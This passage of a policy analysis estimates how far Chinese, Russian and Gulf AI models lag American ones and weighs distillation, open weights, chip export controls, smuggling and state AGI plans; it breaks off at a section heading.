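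CAISI has a stake in the result because it belongs to the department that administers American export controls, and outsiders cannot check its results on a private test. But it settled on its list of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so it probably did not set the model up badly.

The estimated lag also depends on the index. scaling01 found K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, about a quarter to a third of its lag on Epoch's. Short programming jobs and tasks that use software tools make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 was strong at these.

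Percentages are harder still to interpret, because they depend on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 from March 2023 is only 18% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, though few people would call the two models close in ability. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap had shrunk to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. By October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These figures are reasonable evidence that Chinese models improved relative to American ones during 2026, but a 3% gap could still mean a lag of many months.

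All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, but the best model inside each company is the relevant one for a race to automate AI research. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and made it available only to selected customers. scaling01 estimates that it would score 161 on Epoch's index. K3 came out almost five months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos and was well short of that score. Based on the Chinese trend, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to reach 161 around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement, with a likely range of about nine to 14 months. A reply to the online post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* makes a similar argument about the earlier Kimi K2.6. Released models alone suggested a gap of less than two months, but the reply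 puts the true gap at about six because Moonshot probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it.

Chinese models can look better to buyers who care more about what a given sum can achieve than about the highest possible score. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This advantage may not have lasted. By late November, Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models offered the best performance at almost every price, though one DeepSeek model narrowly made the list of best performers at the very lowest prices.

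### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The lag has shrunk from its longest, 14 months, but it has gone up and down since early 2025 without a clear trend.

| Chinese model | Released | American model it matched or passed | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 months | Epoch AI scores |
| Qwen3 (July version) | July 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 7 months | Epoch AI scores |
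| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 5 months | scaling01 |

The gap widened and narrowed over this period, so part of it could easily be mistaken for a lasting trend. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released models that scored about 145 on Epoch's index, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* based its conclusion on CAISI's report on V4 in May 2026, but GLM-5.2 and K3 shortened the lag again within three months. Epoch AI judged in April that the gap had not changed much over time but might well widen, mainly because American companies were adding chips faster. It quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap might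 already be widening.

Because AI progress has sped up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind can fall further behind in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. A seven-month lag amounts to 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 points at the faster one. Edwards and Emberson describe the 8-point gap as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Even a four-month lag at the faster pace would leave the follower 4.7 points short, more than a seven-month lag at the slower pace.

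The same arithmetic applies to the length of software tasks that models can do, measured by how long a person would take to do them. According to scaling01, that length doubles about every four months, so a seven-month lead lets the leader's model handle tasks more than three times as long as the follower's can. If AI systems began to speed up AI research and the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks about 11 times as long.

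## By what routes does a follower catch up?

Chinese companies have stayed roughly four to eight months behind the American frontier by learning from American research, training their models on the answers of American ones, and using American chips, some of them smuggled. They also have strong researchers of their own. Only some of these routes depend on having a leader to copy.

### Published research and moving staff

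The easiest route is to read published research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and companies around the world have built on it since. A paper gives a follower the idea and sometimes the full method, but it leaves out much of the trial and error needed to make the method work on thousands of chips. Engineers who have done that work take what they learned with them when they change jobs. It is hard to measure how much China gains this way, because the engineers and their new employers have little reason to discuss it.

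This route requires somebody to publish, but not necessarily the leader. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire judges that China already equals or surpasses the United States in research talent and algorithms. Chinese developers can also solve problems that American ones don't have. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed its H800 for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American rules. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, that developers could train models in ways that avoided this limit, and that DeepSeek reportedly had a stock of H800s.

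### Open-weight models

A company can download an open-weight model for free and train it further, and the original developer cannot take it back. But a follower can only catch up this way if someone publishes a model close to the frontier, and the leading American companies keep their best models private. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so this route now helps countries behind China more than it helps China.

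The supply of publicly available weights may shrink or end, because companies often stop giving weights away once they need to make a profit, as Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk. According to Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), Chinese companies seemed to be moving in that direction. Moonshot and Z.ai still published strong models that summer. American law does little to restrict publication. A Biden administration rule would have put export controls on some models' weights, but the government never enforced it. The Trump administration formally removed those controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

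### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model gains abilities that would have cost much more to develop from scratch. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A follower that relies on a competitor's model needs the competitor to stay ahead, because the answers reflect only what the stronger model can already do.

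Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly targeted Claude's programming, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

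The American government made a broader accusation in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the Global Times, reported that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. But the ministry did not quite deny the distillation, which it defended as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use.

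Anthropic's accusations are probably true, since it traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot. It is much less clear how much the distillation helped the companies, because none of the disclosures measures that, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out. DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so volume seems a poor guide to results. Billions of tokens is also little compared with the trillions on which developers usually train a large model. However, developers tend to use distilled answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can make a large difference.

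### Theft

A follower that stole a private model's weights would get everything an open-weight release provides. The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI showed that outsiders can get into a leading company, but there is little public evidence that China has obtained a frontier model this way. In May, Anthropic listed smuggled and rented chips, distillation, and the use of American models as research assistants as ways Chinese companies stay close. Anthropic was arguing for tougher measures against China, so it had good reason to mention any stolen weights it knew of. But it might not know of a theft, since a competent thief would try to leave no trace.

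Methods and chip designs are worth less to a thief than model weights, but a single employee can steal them, as Klaus Fuchs did with the design of the atomic bomb. Theft, like distillation, works only if a leader has something to take.

### Falling costs, and knowing that it can be done

Better methods and chips make any given capability cheaper to reach every year. In early 2025, Amodei estimated that the cost was falling roughly fourfold a year, and he thought DeepSeek's famous models were in line with that trend. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after.

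If costs fall fourfold each year and the leader spends *k* times as much on a model, falling costs alone would let the follower afford an equally good one after log *k* / log 4 years. That is a lag of one year if the leader spends four times as much and about 20 months if it spends ten times as much. The actual lag is four to eight months, which falling costs alone could explain if the follower spent 40% to 63% as much as the leader. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which would imply a lag of about 17 months. This estimate is crude, because companies also use data centres to serve customers, and Chinese companies may devote a larger share of their chips to their best models. Still, it suggests that they get considerable help from other routes. Costs keep falling only if somebody keeps improving methods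 and chips, but that doesn't have to be any particular leader.

A follower also gains from knowing that something can be done, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima. DeepSeek may have gained in the same way, since its R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. But the American agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models' reasoning to train R1, so the case doesn't show how quickly DeepSeek would have built it from that knowledge alone.

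### What the chip controls cover

Compute is the hardest input to copy, because a follower cannot download chips. American export controls cover advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and, since December 2024, the high-bandwidth memory they need. The controls also bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Even so, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. McGuire writes that the controls have forced SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to rely on a generation of manufacturing that Nvidia last used for the A100, a chip from 2020.

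In October 2022, the Biden administration banned sales to China of chips at least as good as the A100. Nvidia's H800 stayed within those limits until the administration tightened them a year later. In January 2025, just before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip sales worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

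Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits, but it reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

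A rule issued in January 2026 capped these exports at half of sales to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the cap at about 890,000 chips. Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank that favours strict controls, estimated up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. Actual sales seem to have been much smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100, that would be about 100,000 chips.

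### Smuggled and rented chips

In December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He added that no company could stop this alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. It puts the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, which would be about a third of all the compute in China. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legal buyers, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, and adds an allowance for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal, by how many each probably sold. Nobody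 knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, so its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Even the documented cases are uncertain. In the largest, American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of smuggled compute, 452,000 H100-equivalents, falls well within Epoch AI's range. If either estimate is roughly right, a count of only China's legal imports and domestic output badly understates its compute.

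The controls still have some use despite smuggling on this scale. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that they could never have stopped one company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but might stop it from getting a million. Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole country over several years, and Epoch compares that total with what one American company, xAI, had at the end of 2025.

Chinese companies could also use the best chips legally by renting them abroad, because the controls covered where a chip went and not who used it over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, filled data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship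 models in data centres in the region. Amodei worried less about rented chips than about smuggled ones, since a government can cut off access to rented chips at any time. But a Chinese company would keep any model it had trained before the cutoff.

The Commerce Department moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of compute. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company would need to train a frontier model. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get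 a licence, so it is too early to tell how well the rule works.

The rule is not part of a general tightening. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### How much computing power does China have?

In its May paper, Anthropic cited a forecast that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match McGuire's from December 2025, which he calculated by multiplying the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it was likely to make. They come from his most favourable case for Huawei, in which it makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips and reaches less than 3% in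 2026 and 1% in 2027.

Anthropic also wrote, citing only "one study", that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. Other estimates range from near parity to a hundredfold advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a figure similar to Anthropic's, while CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives a much lower one. The Institute for Progress calculated how the ratio would depend on American policy.

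| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case for Huawei | Nvidia's and Huawei's yearly output | 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 |
| McGuire, median case | Nvidia's and Huawei's yearly output | Over 33 to 1 in 2026, 100 to 1 in 2027 |
| Institute for Progress, no exports or smuggling | Compute from chips made in 2026 | 21–49 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, unrestricted H200 sales | Compute from chips made in 2026 | 1.2–6.7 to 1 |
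| Anthropic's cited study, tighter controls | Compute available to each country | About 11 to 1 |
| RAND, 2025 | Total compute capacity | About 10 to 1 |
| CSIS, end of 2025 | Number of AI chips | About 3 to 1 |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted chips, and notes that the gap in compute is larger because American chips are better. McGuire compared one Chinese company with one American company, so he left out China's other chipmakers and the chips Google and Amazon design. He also left out Nvidia chips in China, which is why his ratios are so much higher than RAND's. For a race between countries, the compute each side can use matters more than what its factories produce. On that measure, the American advantage is probably closer to tenfold than fiftyfold.

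Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese chips are catching up in quality. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chip was about ten times as powerful as the best Chinese one in 2018, but that Nvidia's B200 was only three times as powerful as Huawei's 910C. McGuire put the gap at five times in late 2025 and expected it to reach 17 times by the second half of 2027, based on the two companies' published plans. The early evidence favours McGuire. He expected Huawei's first new chip of 2026 to be weaker than the 910C, and David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, reported in June that the chip still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

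### Do the controls slow China or spur it on?

Critics argue that the controls have given Huawei a protected market. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Its customers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In May, Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, as Forkast reported. Forkast also cites a Bernstein Research projection that by 2028 China will be able to make more AI chips than it needs. Brookings' *Ball game's over* warns that extending the controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies.

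Supporters of the controls can quote Chinese technology executives. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek said again in a December 2025 technical paper that compute was its biggest constraint. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry. These executives want to buy more chips, so they have a reason to complain, but they are also contradicting Chinese officials and state media, who tend to call the controls futile.

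Prices are better evidence than statements of how well Huawei's chips meet Chinese demand. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay that much, and risk losing their suppliers, if Huawei's chips were a good substitute and easy to get. However, most of the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the premium may have shrunk since.

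Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks, since a domestic company's share rises whenever imports fall, even if it makes no more chips. Its growing revenue does show that it is selling more. But even in McGuire's high case, where Huawei makes two and a half times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, its output is only 4% of Nvidia's. The controls are also only part of the reason for Huawei's growth. Anthropic points out that China's big state chip programmes began years before the controls, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* describes the government pushing data centres to use domestic chips.

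The critics also argue that scarcity forces Chinese developers to find methods that need fewer chips. This happened with the H800. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models optimised for domestic chips prove that China can build competitive AI systems. Anthropic replies that finding better methods takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. American companies can also adopt any efficient method that a Chinese company publishes, and they have more chips to use it on. Scarcity has probably made Chinese companies more efficient, but there is little sign that this has made up for the missing chips.

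The dispute is partly about timing. Amodei accepted in early 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, as Nvidia argues. He thought this hardly mattered, because he expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects very powerful AI to take decades could accept all of Amodei's evidence and still conclude that the controls do more harm than good.

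Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers, whose models are often cheaper, and it has asked for tighter limits on their chips since at least April 2025. It now also wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal, which would protect its product. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it makes money selling chips to China. The figures for Huawei do not rely on Anthropic's claims, though McGuire also favours the controls.

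Anthropic's boldest claim is its own estimate that acting now against both chip evasion and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With an 11-to-1 advantage in compute, the earlier calculation gives a lag of about 21 months, so Anthropic's range is plausible for a follower that relies on falling costs alone. To keep China that far behind, the United States would have to stop most of the smuggling, renting and distillation, and so far it has not stopped any of them.

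## Could Russia and other authoritarian states do the same?

China is the only authoritarian state whose AI models are close to the best American ones. Russia trains its own models, but they are probably at least a year behind the best American ones, and it lacks the chips to catch up. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can get the chips, but they get them from the United States, on American conditions. Iran and North Korea mostly use what other countries build.

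A state that can't create advanced AI can still adapt or use a model made elsewhere. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and engineers who have done it before. Adapting someone else's model means downloading its weights and training it further, for example on documents in the local language. This takes a small fraction of the chips. Using foreign AI takes only an account, which the seller can close, or a few servers to run a published model.

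### What Russia is aiming for

Russian leaders talk mostly about independence. In November 2025 Putin called for a national task force on homegrown generative AI, which he described as vital to Russian sovereignty (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). A year later he said Russia must not be in a position where somebody presses a button and everything stops working, according to the state agency RIA Novosti. He also proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036, RT reported.

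Putin's most specific target is for the use of AI. He wants products based on generative AI in all key industries by 2030, partly to create a market for Russian models, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine Profile reported that the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects to register at least two "sovereign" models in spring 2027 and wants schools, hospitals and government offices to give priority to registered Russian models.

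Russia is pursuing AI with less urgency than Stalin pursued the atomic bomb. GMT8 Press' *Putin announced the establishment of a committee to develop Russia's artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee that will write Russia's AI strategy was set up in April 2026, nearly five months after Putin asked for a task force. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at the state-owned bank Sberbank, told the state broadcaster Vesti that Russia should solve its own problems and had no need to beat anyone "in a vacuum". A developer that is behind has an obvious reason to say this, but the government's plans also suggest that beating rivals is not Russia's priority.

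### How far behind are Russian models?

Sberbank builds Russia's best-known AI models, called GigaChat. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026) reported that the bank gave developers free access to that model in July. Sberbank launched GigaChat 4 on 26 November. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), which relies on the bank's own description, reports that the new model can work for several hours without help, planning a task, carrying it out and correcting its mistakes. American companies began selling coding agents that work this way in the first half of 2025, though the early ones were much less capable than those of late 2026.

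Russian AI leaders say their models are six to twelve months behind, depending on the comparison. In September Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones, according to Computerra. Frolov agreed in October and added that they were perhaps 12 months behind the best American ones. Shadaev told a conference in November that Russia was six to eight months behind the leading models, the state agency Prime reported. His figure fits the other two only if he meant Chinese models, because the same lag behind American ones would put Russia about level with China.

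Twelve months is probably optimistic. These are round numbers from people responsible for the results, and developers' own figures can overstate how well their models perform, as DeepSeek's did for V4. Even if Frolov is right, a year is a long time at the recent pace of progress, equivalent to about 14 points on Epoch AI's index.

Frolov also said that Sberbank does its work perhaps a hundred times more cheaply than others. Three days before the launch of GigaChat 4, Vedomosti reported that experts put the cost of developing Sberbank's largest model at 4–6 billion roubles (roughly $50–75 million). If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be more than three years behind if it relied only on falling costs to catch up. So either Frolov is overstating the saving or understating the lag, or Sberbank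 gets a lot of help from other people's work.

Russian companies already draw on Chinese AI work. Sberbank trained its GigaChat 3 Ultra of November 2025 from scratch, but used a design very close to one DeepSeek had published. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, relied on Chinese work more directly for YandexGPT 5 Pro in early 2025, starting its training from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Putin has said that Russia is one of only three countries able to develop homegrown models, according to an article on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. France and the United Arab Emirates have both trained their own, so his claim is wrong unless he was using an unusual standard.

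### Russia's shortage of chips and people

Frolov and Gref both blame the lag on a lack of computing power. The United States cut off sales of advanced chips to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Sberbank uses a stockpile of Western chips, some Chinese ones, and Russian ones that are not yet good enough for frontier work, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in state systems and critical infrastructure because Russia had none of its own to offer, CNews reported. So even a "sovereign" model will probably run on foreign hardware. A supplier could stop selling the chips, though no foreigner could switch the model off remotely just by withdrawing the weights.

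The public figures for Russia's stock of AI chips are old and incomplete. Yandex's three supercomputers on the November 2021 Top500 list had about 3,800 Nvidia A100s between them. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, within five months. Each can hold eight AI chips, so together they could hold up to about 8,900. Russia has surely received other, undetected shipments, but it would take more than 70 as large as the Indian company's to match the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

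Russian companies are using far more AI. Their use of rented chips in the first half of 2026 was about six times that of a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. However, the most common chip among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, a 2021 card for desktop workstations that can run small models but is of little use for training large ones.

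China is the obvious alternative supplier. Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) reported in May that Gref hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but Sberbank would have to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Those companies want more chips than Huawei can make, so Russia is unlikely to get many soon. The Huawei chip on sale at the time was also better suited to running models than training them, and Tom's Hardware did not expect the training version until the last quarter of 2026.

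Many of the people who might have built a Russian frontier model have left. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, cites Arkady Volozh, a founder of Yandex, whose Dutch company Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. No company in Russia could have won that contract, because of sanctions and because customers would fear that the Russian state could access their data. Kiselev describes GigaChat as a niche product for Russian customers, mainly in the state sector.

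Kiselev also argues that any country where a small circle holds all the power is bound to stagnate technologically. China and the Soviet nuclear bomb are strong counterexamples. The war, the sanctions and the emigration explain Russia's position better, and a government could change some of these. A peace settlement that ended the sanctions would give Russia access to chips within months, though winning back the engineers who left would take much longer.

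### The Gulf monarchies

Unlike Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money to spare, cheap energy and permission to buy American chips. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, including one gigawatt for a project with OpenAI. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each company's allowance is about four times the number of chips that the Dell servers could have brought to Russia, and each chip is considerably more powerful.

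The permission came with security and reporting requirements. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. These conditions are the main reason to call the Gulf states partners rather than rivals. They host and pay for American AI rather than copying it against American wishes, and they depend on Washington's permission for the next generation of chips. That dependence protects the United States imperfectly, because a government could still seize the chips on its territory, though it would then have trouble replacing them.

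Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia has matched the world's best models with its own. The Emirates came closest in September 2023 with Falcon 180B, which an Emirati state institute trained from scratch on up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. Falcon was among the best open-weight models of its day but fell short of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was six months older. In September 2025 an Emirati university and G42 built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on top of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Saudi researchers started several versions of their Arabic model, ALLaM, from the weights of Meta's Llama 2. Both countries are therefore good at adapting models, and they can buy access to the best American ones.

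This could change if either country decided to use its chips to build its own frontier model. It would still need to recruit a few hundred experienced researchers from American, European or Chinese companies, and it would need the United States to tolerate the attempt.

### Iran and North Korea

In documented cases, Iran and North Korea have used AI mostly for hacking, fraud and propaganda, with American models. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other state's hackers did. They used it to research military targets and software flaws, and to write deceptive emails and propaganda. North Koreans used it to write job applications, as part of a scheme to place workers secretly in Western companies. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers could not write basic code or professional English without its model, Claude.

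Google concluded at the time that AI was making hackers more productive without giving them new abilities. That finding is nearly two years old, and models have become much better at hacking since. It also covers only the people Google caught, and a group that runs an open-weight model on its own servers leaves no record with an American company.

Kiselev recounts that Western sanctions helped Iranian versions of Amazon and Uber to grow in the 2010s, until members of the elite took the companies from their founders. Iran has programmers, but little access to advanced chips and few large companies that could pay for a frontier model. North Korea's main problem would be smuggling in thousands of chips, powering them and finding people who knew how to use them, rather than raising the money. The FBI held it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange,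 Bybit, in February 2025, at least 20 times the estimated cost of Sberbank's largest model.

### One claim or several?

"China, Russia and others will copy it" combines several claims, and only the one about China is well supported at the frontier.

| Country | Training a frontier model | Adapting others' models | Using foreign AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Roughly 4–8 months behind | Yes, and supplies many of the best open-weight models | Yes, despite American restrictions |
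| Russia | Trains its own, about 12 months behind by Sberbank's estimate | Yes, including Chinese ones | Yes, mainly through open-weight models |
| United Arab Emirates | Has trained its own, below the frontier | Yes, including Chinese ones | Yes, with American approval |
| Saudi Arabia | Has trained its own, below the frontier | Yes, including American ones | Yes, with American approval |
| Iran | No public sign of an attempt | Probably, on a small scale | Yes, for hacking and propaganda |
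| North Korea | No public sign of an attempt | Possibly, on a small scale | Yes, for hacking and fraud |

Open-weight models make these differences matter much less for anyone who only wants to use AI. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, Russia could download a model better than its own, and so could North Korea. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each. Three servers with eight H100s each could hold that, and would cost less than a million dollars at the average price of the servers that went to Russia.

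A state may need only a few servers to hack a company or flood a foreign election with propaganda, but it would need more for AI to do much of its research. Downloading a model also doesn't let a state build a better one. If Chinese and American companies stopped publishing strong models, Iran and North Korea would be left with the last ones they had downloaded, and Russia would have to rely much more on its own chips and researchers. Vedomosti reported in October that Sberbank sees open models as a tool of influence over the world market. For now, Chinese companies have much more of that influence than Sberbank, including over what Russia can use.

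## Is China trying to win a race to general AI?

China's leading AI companies are trying to build AGI, and several of their heads say so. The government's aims are less clear. Most of its visible effort goes into spreading AI through the economy and replacing American chips, and it has announced no deadline or budget for AGI. But AGI appears in the latest five-year plan, and officials have begun to describe the best American models as a threat to China's security.

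### Plans and money

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). Officials wrote it five years before ChatGPT, when AI mostly meant technologies such as face recognition and driverless cars, yet people often cite it as proof that China is racing to AGI. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab accepts that this was a safe reading in 2017.

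The government's biggest recent AI policy, the AI Plus programme, promotes the use of AI in fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. In August 2025 the State Council set targets of 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with models a year behind the best American ones.

The five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 continues AI Plus. Yang Jianlei (2026), writing in the Communist Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, quotes the plan's aim to exploit China's plentiful data, complete range of industries and many opportunities to apply AI. But Qian points out that the plan also lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term can't simply mean those models. AGI is therefore an official goal of some kind, though possibly a minor one, since five-year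 plans name many technologies. Chen Zhimin's (2026) summary of the government's AI aims for the period, published in the *People's Daily*, lists chips, cloud platforms, data sets, open-source software and low-carbon computing, but not AGI.

China's government spends a lot on AI, but the country as a whole spends much less than America. In mid-2025 Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) that year, with about 400 billion yuan of it from the government. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta alone spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. The gap in private investment is even wider. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in America and $9 billion in China, but that comparison leaves out Chinese state funding, which partly takes the place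 of private investment.

These totals can't show whether the government is racing. Its share of the spending in 2025 was estimated at about 0.3% of China's GDP, not far below the roughly 0.4% of GDP that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year. But the Manhattan Project had one goal, while China's government is spreading its money over data centres, chip factories and many uses of AI. There is no public sign of a single state project to build AGI.

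### What the companies want

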